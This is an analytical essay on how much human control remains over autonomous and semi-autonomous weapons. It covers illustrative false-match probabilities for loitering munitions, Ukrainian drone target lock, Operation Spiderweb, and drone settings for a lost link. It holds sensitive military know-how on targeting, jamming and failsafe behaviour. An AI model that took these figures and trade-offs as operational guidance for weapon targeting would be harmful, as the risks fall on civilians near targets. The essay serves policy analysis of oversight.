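The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. Suppose a munition with a camera and recognition software is searching 4 km² for a military truck, with no link to an operator. The area contains 12 civilian vehicles, and the software has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each one for the target at some point in the search. The truck has already driven away, so the munition cannot find it first.

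The software has a 98 percent chance of getting one vehicle right, so its chance of getting all twelve right is 0.98^12, or about 78.5 percent. That leaves about a 21.5 percent chance of at least one false match, which would lead the munition to attack the wrong vehicle.

A smaller area or a longer search changes the number of vehicles, but the same formula applies. The last two rows assume that two more civilian vehicles enter the area every minute.

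| Search | Civilian vehicles | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| Half the area (2 km²) | 6 | about 11% |
| Whole area (4 km²), no new traffic | 12 | about 21.5% |
| Whole area for 5 minutes, with traffic | 22 | about 36% |
| Whole area for 30 minutes, with traffic | 72 | about 77% |

Halving the area roughly halves the risk if the vehicles are evenly spread. But if 60 more vehicles pass through in half an hour, the risk rises to more than three times what it was. On a busy road, a small search area therefore does little to protect traffic if the commander allows a long search. At two vehicles a minute, more than a thousand would pass in nine hours, and a false match would be practically certain.

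The risk also depends on whether the real target is there. Suppose the military truck is still among the original twelve civilian vehicles, the software is certain to recognise it, and the munition comes across the thirteen vehicles in random order. The chance that it hits a civilian vehicle then drops from 21.5 percent to about 11 percent, because it will often hit the truck first. Old information can therefore increase the risk in two ways, since more civilians may have arrived and the target, whose destruction would have ended the search, may have left.

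A limit on the number of attacks, by contrast, caps the damage but doesn't reduce the chance of a mistake. In the half-hour search, the software would make an average of 72 × 0.02 = 1.44 false matches. A single munition has a 77 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and because it can hit only one, it hits 0.77 on average. If two munitions share the search and each attacks a different match, the average rises to about 1.19, and with more munitions it approaches 1.44.

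These results assume that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake does not make another more likely. Real errors often share a cause, such as bad light or an unfamiliar type of vehicle. Suppose the software makes no errors on nine days out of ten, and snow on the tenth raises its error rate to 20 percent per vehicle. The average is still 2 percent, but on the snowy day the chance of at least one false match among twelve vehicles is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93 percent. Halving the area only reduces that chance to 74 percent.

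Averaged over all ten days, the chance is about 9 percent, lower than in the independent case. A commander who saw only the averages might be reassured and launch in the snow.

In an extreme case, all twelve vehicles are the same model of delivery van, and the software mistakes either all or none of them for targets. The chance of a false match is 2 percent whether the area holds two vans or twelve, so a smaller area does not reduce it unless it excludes every van. If the error occurs, each van is a possible target, and a group of munitions could hit several in turn. Commanders therefore need to know under what conditions the software fails as well as how often.

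Accurate software and limits on time and area can partly replace each other, but only in preventing mistakes about what an object is. In the example, cutting the error rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent lowers the risk of the half-hour search from 77 percent to about 13 percent, if errors are independent. That is close to the risk of the 2 km² search with the poorer software. This partly supports a view that Boulanin and colleagues found among some experts, that technology is the only real limit on autonomy and a more capable weapon would need less control by its user.

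### What limits leave undecided

Limits on time and area do not determine which of several qualifying objects the munition attacks. If two military trucks are in the area, one on an empty track and the other beside a market, both fit the instruction, and the munition attacks whichever it matches first. A Harop operator looking at both could choose the truck on the empty track or wait for the other to drive off.

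A munition following preset limits will not detect a surrender unless it is designed to. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. If a radar crew walks out with a white flag while the radar is still transmitting, Harpy's receiver picks up the same signal as before. Designers could build a camera system that recognises a white flag, but Boulanin and colleagues point out that such a system would still lack a person's ability to adapt to the situation, or to show mercy when the law does not require it.

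Limits on time and area reduce the risk that civilians will arrive near the target during the search, but do not remove it. A ten-minute search leaves less time for a family to stop beside the target than a nine-hour one. If a family does stop there, the limits will not prevent the attack, because the munition is still within its permitted area and time. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone can ensure compliance with the law in most fighting, and conclude that human supervision is needed in all but the most static and predictable surroundings.

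The study also claims that militaries operate all existing autonomous weapons under direct human supervision, although it says only that most loitering munitions are meant to be used that way. IAI's description of Harpy is hard to reconcile with the broader claim.

### Why a radar is an easier target than a truck

Harpy's defenders can fairly reply to much of this that the 2 percent in the example was for a camera trying to tell trucks apart, whereas a receiver can compare a radar's signal with those of known military types. Very few civilians own anything that transmits like an air defence radar. If the chance of confusion were 1 in 10,000 for each civilian transmitter, twelve of them would give a total risk of about 0.1 percent. Airports, ships and weather services do use radars, and IAI's brochure gives no error rate, so the true figure is unknown. It is still reasonable to expect far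 fewer mistakes about identity than with trucks.

A military radar also remains a lawful target regardless of how it is being used, because the ICRC classes it as a military objective "by nature". ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) calls for a rule restricting autonomous weapons to such objects, after negotiators removed one from the United Nations draft. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops and then returns. A munition that strikes the bus once it is back in ordinary service has hit a civilian target, even if the software recognised the bus correctly.

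The ICRC puts tanks in the same legal category as radars. A tank remains military throughout the search, but it is harder to recognise than a radar because it does not emit an identifying signal, and on camera it might look like another tracked vehicle. An ordinary truck can be hard to identify as military and may not remain so during the search, since armies and civilians drive the same models and a truck can change hands. People are harder still, because anyone can surrender or be wounded between launch and impact. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. It is not seeking a ban on all the others, as one of its officials explained in Al-Monitor (2026).

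A radar at the edge of a town is a military objective, but the proportionality of the attack depends on how many people are nearby when Harpy dives, and Harpy's receiver cannot detect them. The ICRC's position paper would therefore also confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and require supervision and a way to intervene or, where necessary, self-destruction. Harpy clearly passes the ICRC's test on target type, but it is less clear from the paper's wording whether self-destruction after a short search could make up for the lack of an operator.

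Boulanin and colleagues accept that supervision might be unnecessary in a few narrow cases, when the target is an object and the limits and surroundings together make it certain enough that no protected people or objects are at risk. A brief Harpy search around an isolated battery in the desert could be such a case. But Harop's list of targets also includes supply depots and command posts. A supply depot might be a rented warehouse that the army emptied last week, and a command post might be a few rooms in an apartment building. A Harop that loses its link should not select either kind of target on its own, however small its search area.

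## Ukrainian first-person-view drones with target lock

Target lock is meant for cases where the link fails after a pilot has marked an object on the screen. A Harop that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target, by contrast, has no human choice to carry out. A pilot from Ukraine's 58th brigade with the call sign Mex hit a tank with the help of target lock. He says in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that without the extra guidance his crew "simply could not hit it".

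People use the term "target lock" for functions of very different quality. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* examined one of the first claimed uses, a video of an FPV drone striking a Russian tank at the edge of a tree line, and judged the claims about it overblown. The drone may have just held its last course after the link broke. That is enough to hit a parked tank, but if the tank drives off, the drone hits whatever is now in its place. A real lock follows the target as it moves, but the two functions look the same on video when the tank is parked.

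### One attack on the pilot's screen

Russian forces reportedly intercepted the video signal of a Ukrainian FPV drone, and a Telegram channel published the recording. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the recording, drawing on the trade outlet Defense Express. A signal-loss warning appears several times early in the recording as contact fails and returns. At 56 seconds, a menu appears with a message that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. By 1 minute 2 seconds, the drone has locked on, the word "Aim" has changed to "Attacking", and the drone needs no further input from the pilot.

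The pilot selected the target and approved the strike in the roughly six seconds between the prompt and the attack, though the pilot may have been watching the target for longer. UNIAN explains that if jamming then breaks the link, the drone keeps flying.

If the link had failed permanently ten seconds earlier, the drone would have had no target to follow. According to the commander quoted by NDTV, many of the Ukrainian drones that lost their video during the Starshield disruption fell from the sky. A separate setting determines what a drone should do if it loses contact before anyone has marked a target. That setting mattered a great deal in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025.

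### What the TFL-1, the Bumblebee and the Hornet leave to a person

The TFL-1 is a small computer and camera that The Fourth Law fits to cheap FPV drones. It takes over for the last 500 metres of a flight. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (NPR, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of a test in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone by hand and selected a car that a company employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. The pilot let go of the stick and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. The module's software was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, but the head of the test team said that humans select the target.

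On this evidence, the TFL-1 leaves the pilot to search for a target, identify it and decide to attack it. But the company arranged the demonstration, and its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that such software can navigate, fly towards a target or choose one autonomously. He also said that drones which decide for themselves what counts as a target may come "some years in the future". The simplest reading of these remarks is that the company considers autonomous target selection possible but has not put it into the drone that NPR saw.

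The Bumblebee's software suggests targets to the pilot. The drone is an FPV quadcopter from Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 24 Kanal's *Роботы-убийцы*, a platoon commander in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade says that green squares on the screen mark enemy infantry or equipment the drone has recognised. The pilot can press a button to lock onto one of them, or mark a different object with a mouse and flip a switch. The drone then flies to the target. ЦАМТО's *Американская компания Perennial Autonomy поставляет ВСУ БЛА Bumblebee V1*, a Russian digest of a Jane's report, gives a matching account from a source close to the company, who says that the software identifies targets, a human orders the strike, and the makers deliberately did not make the drone fully autonomous.

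The commander's word "enemy" probably overstates what the software can recognise. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, says in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that software trained on footage from Ukraine's mostly cheap analogue cameras can tell a tank from a human, but cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She was speaking of Ukrainian drones in general, and the Bumblebee may do better. If it doesn't, a green square around a person shows only that the software has detected a person, and the pilot has to judge whether that person is an enemy. A tired pilot who has seen many correct squares may stop making that judgement. The squares can also draw the pilot's attention away from people the software has missed.

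The Hornet is larger and flies much farther. Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026) gives its wingspan as about 2 metres. United24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* cites an unnamed source in the German newspaper BILD, who gives a range of up to 100 kilometres and a warhead of roughly five kilograms. Zhluktenko names the Hornet among the drones with target lock. If its operator marks a truck and the dive then breaks the satellite connection, the Hornet continues towards a target that a person chose, as a small FPV drone with a TFL-1 does.

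A drone with a TFL-1 of the kind NPR saw should not attack if it loses contact before its operator marks a target. Whether a Hornet would attack is less clear, because its ability to select a target itself is disputed. Euromaidan Press describes Hornets over the Russian rear "each looking for a truck to blow up", which could mean that the software searches for trucks or that an operator does so through the drone's camera.

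### Sixteen seconds without contact

Suppose, for illustration, that an FPV drone flies at 25 metres per second and loses its link 400 metres from a parked truck. It reaches the truck 400 ÷ 25 = 16 seconds later. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 24 metres in that time, so someone the pilot last saw 24 metres from the truck can be beside it at impact.

CSIS reports a video delay of two to three seconds, so the pilot's last useful picture shows the road as it was 18 or 19 seconds before impact.

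If the truck drives away at 10 metres per second, the drone gains only 15 metres on it each second and needs about 27 seconds to catch it. The truck covers about 270 metres in that time, so although the pilot chose the target, the driver's route determines where the drone explodes. That could be in a village that never appeared in the video.

The drone can fly for longer without contact if the pilot locks on from farther away. The next table assumes a parked truck, a constant drone speed of 25 metres per second, and the worst case for the link, in which it fails immediately after the lock. The TFL-1 takes over at 500 metres. According to CSIS, onboard software recognises targets in combat at an average range of 1 kilometre, and at 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

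| Distance at which the link fails | Time without contact | Distance a person can walk |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 16 seconds | 24 m |
| 500 m | 20 seconds | 30 m |
| 1 km | 40 seconds | 60 m |
| 2 km | 80 seconds | 120 m |

The longer range, which CSIS presents as progress, helps a pilot lock on before jamming starts, but the pilot may have to choose the target from a poorer view. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. That is hard to reconcile with the CSIS figures unless the two were describing different cameras. If the manufacturer was right about the cheap ones, a pilot who locks on at that distance is marking a shape they cannot identify. The picture improves as the drone gets closer, so if the link fails early, the pilot never gets the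 clearest view.

Some jamming covers too wide an area for target lock to overcome. Russia now has a system that disrupts Starlink connections over about 20 square kilometres, according to HotNews.ro's *Rusia încearcă să bruieze sistemul Starlink al lui Elon Musk*, which carries Reuters reporting. If that area is a circle, its radius is about 2.5 kilometres. A drone flying at 25 metres per second towards a target at the centre would be out of contact for 100 seconds, and its operator would have to mark the target from farther away than the longest range CSIS reports. An army that controls its drones by satellite and wants to hit such targets has a strong reason to want drones that find targets themselves.

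Another approach applies a human's choice of target over a much longer distance. The Kyiv Independent watched a test in western Ukraine in which an expensive reconnaissance drone, the V-BAT, photographed a car from every side and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which used its own camera to find the same car. Rain blurred the camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes, but the operators did not intervene before it corrected itself. This is closer to target lock than to a search for any vehicle, because a person had chosen that particular car. However, a car can change drivers or pick up passengers in 20 minutes and still match its photographs.

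### How the pilot's choice can come undone

The software can switch from the marked object to something else. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Nobody appears to have been hurt, but the software could not have distinguished the debris from a family's shelter.

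Better recognition makes some tracking errors less likely. According to Azhnyuk, older systems lock onto a patch of the picture, which they can lose when light or cover changes. His software is supposed to recognise the object itself and keep hold of it. This should help when a truck drives through shade. But if the truck goes behind a building, the software could mistakenly switch to a second truck of the same kind, and the lock would look steady even if someone were watching live video.

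A target can also disappear from view. The Khartia commander recalls Russian infantry who ran into some branches for cover before a Bumblebee killed them with a dropped munition. If the video link is working when the target disappears, the pilot can wait, look from another side or give up. Without the link, the drone has to break off, continue to the target's last known position or search again, and only the designers know which it will do. Searching again carries the most risk for bystanders, because the software may lock onto an object that no person chose.

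Even when the lock works perfectly, an attack can go wrong because somebody has walked into the blast area. The 24 metres in the example are harmless on an empty track at night but may not be outside a shop, and a pilot can usually tell which kind of place it is before locking on.

Finally, the pilot may have misidentified the target from the start. Ukrainian drone crews told Reuters that Russia hides fuel and other military supplies in civilian vehicles. This endangers civilian drivers, since a pilot who has learned that a civilian lorry may carry army fuel will be more willing to attack the next one. Target lock does not correct such a mistake, and it makes the drone more likely to hit the vehicle when an ordinary drone with a bad link might have missed.

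### Calling the attack off

CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators have an override, which should include breaking off an attack while the link lasts, but it was describing Ukrainian practice in general, not any particular model. The public accounts of the TFL-1 and the Bumblebee explain how a pilot starts an attack. NPR describes the pilot putting down the stick, and the Khartia crew describe flipping a switch, but neither explains how a pilot takes back control. The TFL-1 test team told NPR that it had safeguards, but mentioned only that humans select the target. Zhluktenko's statement that a human stays in the loop doesn't explain how a pilot would take back control of the Hornet either. A buyer should want to see a demonstration of both the lock and an abort after the drone has started its dive.

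Once the command link is lost, only a rule already in the software can end the attack. A rule to break off when the lock fails would not protect someone who has walked up to the targeted truck, because the drone would still be locked on to the truck. A rule to spare civilians would need software that can recognise them, which Bondar says these drones do not have. The software can detect people, so in principle the drone could break off whenever anyone is close to the vehicle. Few armies would accept this rule, because military trucks usually have soldiers in or around them.

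### How often the drones hit

Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade using modules from his company, The Fourth Law, had raised its hit rate from 20 to 80 percent. The results were preliminary, and he sells the modules. CSIS's figures for drones without and with such software are close to his, but the company demonstrated its module to the CSIS researchers, so both sets of figures may come from the same source.

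CSIS adds that crews now need one or two drones for a target that used to take eight or nine. This is mostly the same claim as the higher success rate, because a crew needs five to ten drones per hit on average at a 10 to 20 percent success rate and fewer than one and a half at 70 to 80 percent.

The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War was less positive. After testing machine-vision drones for almost two years, he called the technology "raw" in May 2025 and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used along the front. It had trouble following moving targets, and pilots struggled to get quadcopters close enough to use it. Fixed-wing drones on longer flights did better. His account deserves some weight because a manufacturer has little reason to criticize his own kind of product. But his software may have been worse than a competitor's, and the technology has had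 more than a year to improve since.

None of these sources gives a count of launches and hits that an outsider could check, and hit rates vary widely depending on what is counted. If a unit launches 100 drones, 50 get close enough to lock on, and 40 of those hit, the unit can truthfully report a hit rate of 80 percent of the drones that locked on or 40 percent of all launches. The definition of a hit also varies. CSIS says that the precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. This imprecision matters much more next to a house than on a field road.

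Assessing human oversight also requires knowing what the other drones hit, which a hit rate doesn't show. If 80 in 100 drones strike the marked target, the remaining 20 may have landed in a ditch or on somebody's car, and the hit rate counts both as misses. The 80 hits also include any cases in which the pilot marked the wrong object and the drone hit it.

Target lock may nevertheless reduce some dangers to civilians. A drone that loses its link can also crash with its explosives in a place nobody chose. An army that needs two drones per target instead of nine leaves far fewer of them lying in fields and gardens. If the hit rates are anywhere near those claimed, this is a good argument for target lock over an unreliable radio link, but a weaker one where the crew could have used a link that does not fail.

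### From small numbers in 2024 to wide use in 2026

Reuters reported in The Christian Science Monitor that only a small part of Ukraine's drone fleet had automated guidance in late 2024. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about half a percent of annual production. CSIS concluded that real autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, because software performed separate functions such as recognition or steering, and people still decided what to attack.

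In early June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War similarly judged that neither side had used drones with artificial intelligence or machine learning at scale. It cites CSIS among its sources for this, so the two judgements are not fully independent. The Kyiv Independent, however, describes software that completes the last stretch of the flight as fairly standard on Ukrainian FPV drones, and compares it to an ordinary camera's focus tracking. Whether such a simple function counts as artificial intelligence is partly a matter of marketing, as Bondar also suspects.

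By late 2026, the judgement about scale is out of date. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the TFL-1 drone, according to NPR, and ЦАМТО reports that Ukraine has received tens of thousands of Bumblebees over the past few years. Together with the Hornets that Janes counted, these drones are clearly more than a trial. It is harder to establish what share of all drones have target lock. In *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026), Azhnyuk says that Ukraine will produce over 7 million FPV drones this year, but not how many will have it.

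The judgement about human choice has held up better. In August 2026 Zhluktenko still described a person selecting the target and software finishing the attack, and the NPR reporters saw the same division of work. Reports of drones that choose their own targets, such as those from the test near Chasiv Yar, concern a different function. Some companies want more autonomy. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, expects "practically autonomous" operations within months, with some human supervision, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. One motive, according to the same article, is to let a smaller army control more drones with fewer operators.

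Azhnyuk argues for going further because of speed. He told NPR that if Russian systems decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or days, Ukraine loses and can then no longer argue about ethics. This may well be right for air defence, where a slow reaction lets the attacker through, but it is less convincing for an FPV pilot who is already looking at a truck. In the intercepted recording, the human part of the decision took about six seconds, and a Russian supply truck does not become more dangerous in that time. The better argument for removing the pilot's choice is that jamming may prevent the pilot from making it.

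### Fibre-optic drones and a second drone that watches

Some FPV drones keep their video link despite radio jamming by trailing an optical fibre. Russia began using such drones in large numbers in mid-2024, and the Institute for the Study of War reports that both armies turned to them partly because machine vision was developing too slowly. The pilot sees the target until impact and can steer away in the last second if a child runs into the road. The pilot's recording also covers the whole attack, whereas a radio drone's recording stops when the video link is lost.

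A fibre-optic drone becomes inoperable if its fibre breaks, and Euromaidan Press notes that drones with target lock can carry heavier loads. A pilot using a fibre link can also misidentify a vehicle, although the close view at the end of the flight gives a better chance of noticing the mistake.

The legal duty to take care in choosing weapons applies to a crew that has both a fibre-optic drone and a target-lock drone ready. If a truck is parked beside a bus stop within reach of both, the crew would need a good reason to send the target-lock drone, because its pilot may have no video for the last 16 seconds. If the truck is beyond the fibre's reach or in an empty field, the crew could easily justify that choice.

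A second drone that watches the attack is a partial remedy when no fibre is available. It helps most if the attacking drone has lost only its video, because the pilot can then use the second drone's picture and still send a command to break off. If the command link is also lost, the second crew can see the attack but cannot stop it.

The second drone can still record the strike if it is close enough. In the early video that TWZ examined, another drone filmed the strike on the tank from so far away that no details of the attacking drone were visible. To determine whether the software stayed on the right object, an investigator would need both the image on the pilot's screen at the moment of the lock and the second drone's video of the impact, because video of the explosion alone cannot show which vehicle the pilot had marked.

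## Operation Spiderweb: what a drone is set to do when the signal drops

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, people chose the targets before the drones took off, whereas a pilot with target lock picks the target during the flight. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) hid small FPV drones in trucks, sent the trucks near the bases and opened the roofs remotely. Some drones then lost their signal and, according to the SBU, continued the attack.

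### Who flew the drones

Pilots in Kyiv guided 117 drones over mobile phone networks, according to UNN's *The most audacious operation of modern warfare*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* notes that the farthest base attacked, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Vasyl Maliuk, who led the operation as head of the SBU, says in UNN's *Head of the SSU revealed some details of the "Spiderweb" special operation* that each pilot was assigned a specific aircraft to attack and given a route and a model of the terrain with its buildings.

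Ukraine released recordings of the control screen. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) identifies the software shown as a common autopilot program that can also fly a planned route by itself, and says the pilots probably took manual control only once the drones had reached the bases. An outside analyst told Scripps News much the same. If they are right, software flew the first part of the attack and a human flew the last and most important part, provided the link was working. In an FPV attack with target lock, the order is reversed.

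### What Ukraine says happened without a signal

The Security Service of Ukraine says in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that some drones lost their signal and switched to a planned route "using AI". The warhead then went off automatically after "making contact with a specific target". This is the attacker's own account, and the agency does not say how many drones it applies to.

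The statement could describe two different kinds of weapon. A drone might have followed its route to where a bomber stood and exploded on contact, using an ordinary impact fuze. This needs no artificial intelligence, since hobby autopilots can follow a route. Or camera software might have recognised the bomber at the end of the route and steered the drone into it. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software to hit weak spots. CSIS thinks such software probably helped the pilots aim, but says there is no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted strike on its own.

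If someone had towed a bomber away overnight, a drone of the simpler kind would have hit bare concrete, while one with recognition software might have turned towards the next bomber. Later accounts have blurred this difference. UNIAN, citing Business Insider, writes that the warheads went off when the drones *detected* their targets. The SBU's own word, "contact", is safer to rely on and implies a much smaller role for the software.

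The SBU mentions no way of calling off a drone that had lost its signal. Chatham House describes the signal losses as temporary, so some pilots may have regained control before impact. The published videos mostly show drones whose link still worked, so they reveal little about what happened to the others. The launch trucks blew up afterwards, which CSIS explains as a way to stop Russia copying the technology. The explosions also destroyed evidence of how the SBU had set up the drones.

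### Claimed and confirmed losses

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) claimed in June 2025 that its drones had hit 41 aircraft and damaged most of them beyond repair. A year later, the SBU's *June 1, 2025* listed 41 aircraft as destroyed.

Outside counts of destroyed aircraft are much lower. Janes compared videos with satellite images from before and after the attack and found 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. American officials told Reuters that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025). A senior NATO official quoted by Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) put the number of damaged aircraft at 40, close to the Ukrainian figure, but the number destroyed at only 10 to 13.

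Part of the gap comes from what counts as a hit. SBU footage shows strikes at two bases, Ivanovo and Dyagilevo, where satellite images show no significant damage. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* suggests that some drones there may not have exploded, or may have done damage too small to see in the images.

Even if 41 of the 117 drones each hit a different aircraft, that leaves 76 drones to account for. Some probably struck an aircraft that another drone had already hit, and Russia says it repelled the attacks at two of the four bases. But Ukraine has not published where the others came down, or whether any of them were flying without a signal at the time.

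### Five settings for a lost link

A drone that loses its link will still do something, even if it only keeps flying in the direction of the pilot's last command, so somebody has to choose its behaviour in advance. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot, lists options for civil users, including holding position, returning, landing and stopping the motors. By default, PX4 first holds the drone in place for a few seconds so that the user can notice the problem and step in.

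Users can also tell PX4 to ignore a lost link in certain flight modes. This is sensible for a drone photographing a wheat field along a planned route. If the drone carries a warhead and the route ends at a target, the same setting means the attack goes ahead without the link.

For an armed drone, the main options are these:

| Setting | What it preserves of the human decision | What it costs the mission |
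|---|---|---|
| Return | The attack stops, and a person decides afresh before another launch | The drone needs enough battery or fuel for the way back, and brings explosives towards its own crew |
| Wait for the link | The pilot can still approve or refuse if contact comes back | The drone uses up its battery and gives defenders time to shoot it down |
| Land or crash safely | The attack ends, since nobody is there to supervise it | The army loses the drone, the enemy may capture it, and explosives may lie where civilians find them |
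| Self-destruct | The attack ends | The army loses the drone every time, and the explosion happens wherever the link failed |
| Continue the attack | The earlier choice stands, but nobody can revise it | Very little, because the risk falls on whoever is near the target |

A drone set to wait for the signal needs another setting to fall back on, because its battery eventually runs out. Waiting also works badly inside a jammed area, where the drone can circle until it falls without ever regaining the link. Flying back to the last place with a good signal would be better, if the drone can still navigate.

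UNIAN reports that Origin Robotics, maker of the Latvian interceptor Blaze, told Business Insider that a person confirms each engagement and that the drone destroys itself if the link breaks. Self-destruction is comparatively easy to adopt for an interceptor because it often flies over the defender's own population, which the army has good reason to protect from a stray weapon, and the crew may have time to launch another.

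Ending an attack when the signal drops can put civilians at greater risk than continuing it. The Spiderweb drones took off from fuel stations and roadside parking areas. A drone that lost its link just after take-off and dropped to the ground would have left a live warhead near a public road, whereas one that continued would have carried it to a military airfield. The drones could not return because the trucks blew up and the crews were in Kyiv.

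A crew can also use different settings at different stages. A drone could turn back if the link fails before anyone has chosen a target and continue if it fails afterwards. This would preserve the pilot's choice of target without letting software choose another. Governments have begun to write rules on this. An American rule covers weapons that lose communications, and the United Nations draft includes a clause on deactivation and self-destruction.

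### When the enemy's jammer removes the pilot

With any of the first four settings, a jammer stops or delays the attack. If the drone is set to continue, the jammer cuts off the pilot and the attack goes on. In that case, the soldier who turns on the jammer to stop the attack may not know how the drone is set, but determines when human supervision ends and how long the drone flies without it.

Russia's mobile internet shutdowns, intended to counter drones, have the same effect on a larger scale. Bob Tollast, a land warfare expert, says in RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026) that keeping drones off a civilian network means blacking out large areas. If Russia had done this around the air bases on 1 June, it could have cut many pilots off from their drones at once. Drones with a planned route to a bomber could have carried on without anyone in Kyiv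 being able to call them back.

An army that expects jamming and goes ahead anyway is responsible for what the drone hits, even though the enemy jammed the signal, because it decided in advance to attack without supervision whenever jamming occurs. If the link fails on four flights out of five, unsupervised attack is the normal way the weapon works, even if the army calls it a backup. Because jammers tend to be placed near valuable equipment, a pilot attacking equipment in a town loses the video where bystanders are most likely to be.

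The military reply is that a weapon that aborts its attack when jammed is useless where jamming is constant, because the enemy could protect any depot or radar with a jammer. Ukraine's defence ministry says that jamming is often heaviest near fixed targets, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026). The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that Mex, the pilot who credited target lock with his hit on a tank, was attacking from about 20 kilometres away. An army that never let a drone continue after losing its signal would have to give up many such attacks, including some on lawful targets with no civilians nearby.

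Jamming may matter less at long range than this suggests. In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Ukraine's Azov Corps estimates that electronic warfare makes up only about 10 percent of efforts against drones. The rest includes nets, interceptor drones and hundreds of people with shotguns. This is one officer's rough figure, and Russia would surely jam more if jamming alone made drones abort their attacks.

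The reply makes a convincing case for having some weapons that continue an attack after the link fails. How widely the argument applies depends on what the human had chosen before then, and a parked bomber is an unusually favourable example.

### Parked bombers and moving trucks

Planners can choose a bomber as a target days in advance. In satellite images from 29 May, three days before the attack, Janes found two of the bombers that the drones may have damaged at Olenegorsk (the base the SBU calls Olenya). Like a radar, a bomber is military by nature, and an air base is closed to the public. If the link drops, the pilot could have learned little in the remaining minutes that would have made the attack unlawful.

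A truck on a supply road, unlike a parked bomber, can move far away between the time a drone loses its link and the time it arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone flying at 40 metres per second loses its link 20 kilometres from the target. It arrives 20,000 ÷ 40 = 500 seconds later, which is over 8 minutes, compared with a few seconds in a short FPV attack. By then, a truck driving at 15 metres per second can be 15 × 500 = 7,500 metres away, or 7.5 kilometres.

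If the truck could have gone either way along the road, the drone has 15 kilometres of road to search. If it could have turned off in any direction, the search area is a circle of about 177 square kilometres. Software may find a truck of the right type, but after 8 minutes the operator's choice of one vehicle has in effect become an instruction to attack any vehicle like it.

In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described drones that fly up to 200 kilometres behind the front and recognise equipment when they arrive. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) reports that when a drone reaches an air defence position, its software identifies a launcher or radar, designates it as the target and steers the dive. On this description, people choose the position and the type of equipment, and the software picks the individual object.

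According to the ministry's account, reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, the operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map, where onboard systems take over. The handover would therefore happen even with a perfect link. An operator who still had video might be able to watch and intervene, but the account does not mention this.

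The ministry also says that the software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface and engine heat. This avoids wasting drones on decoys but does not protect civilians. An inflatable launcher fails the test because it has no warm engine, but a farmer's lorry is a real vehicle and has one. Russian units have started painting zebra stripes on military trucks to confuse the software. If that works, the software could match an unpainted civilian truck of the same model more closely than a painted military one.

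Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has described the human role in two ways. Its *Middle-strike operations* says that the Hornet, FP-2 and Bulava drones can scan the ground in the final kilometres and identify targets independently. Its *Smart weapons* says that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. Both can be true while the link works, because the software can propose a truck and the operator can approve it. If the link fails before anyone has approved a truck, either the drone does not attack or the operator's "final decision" was to choose a map square and a type of vehicle before the drone had found anything.

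The Azov officer, whose unit flies modified Hornets, comes closest to explaining what a drone is set to do when the signal drops. Units divide a road into sections and send drones there in "hunting mode", with a list of priority vehicles from intelligence. He told Altman that a drone can recognise a target and attack it without the operator. His unit's policy is that only the operator decides, but in the same answer he said this is "usually" what happens, and that the process can run without a human "if necessary".

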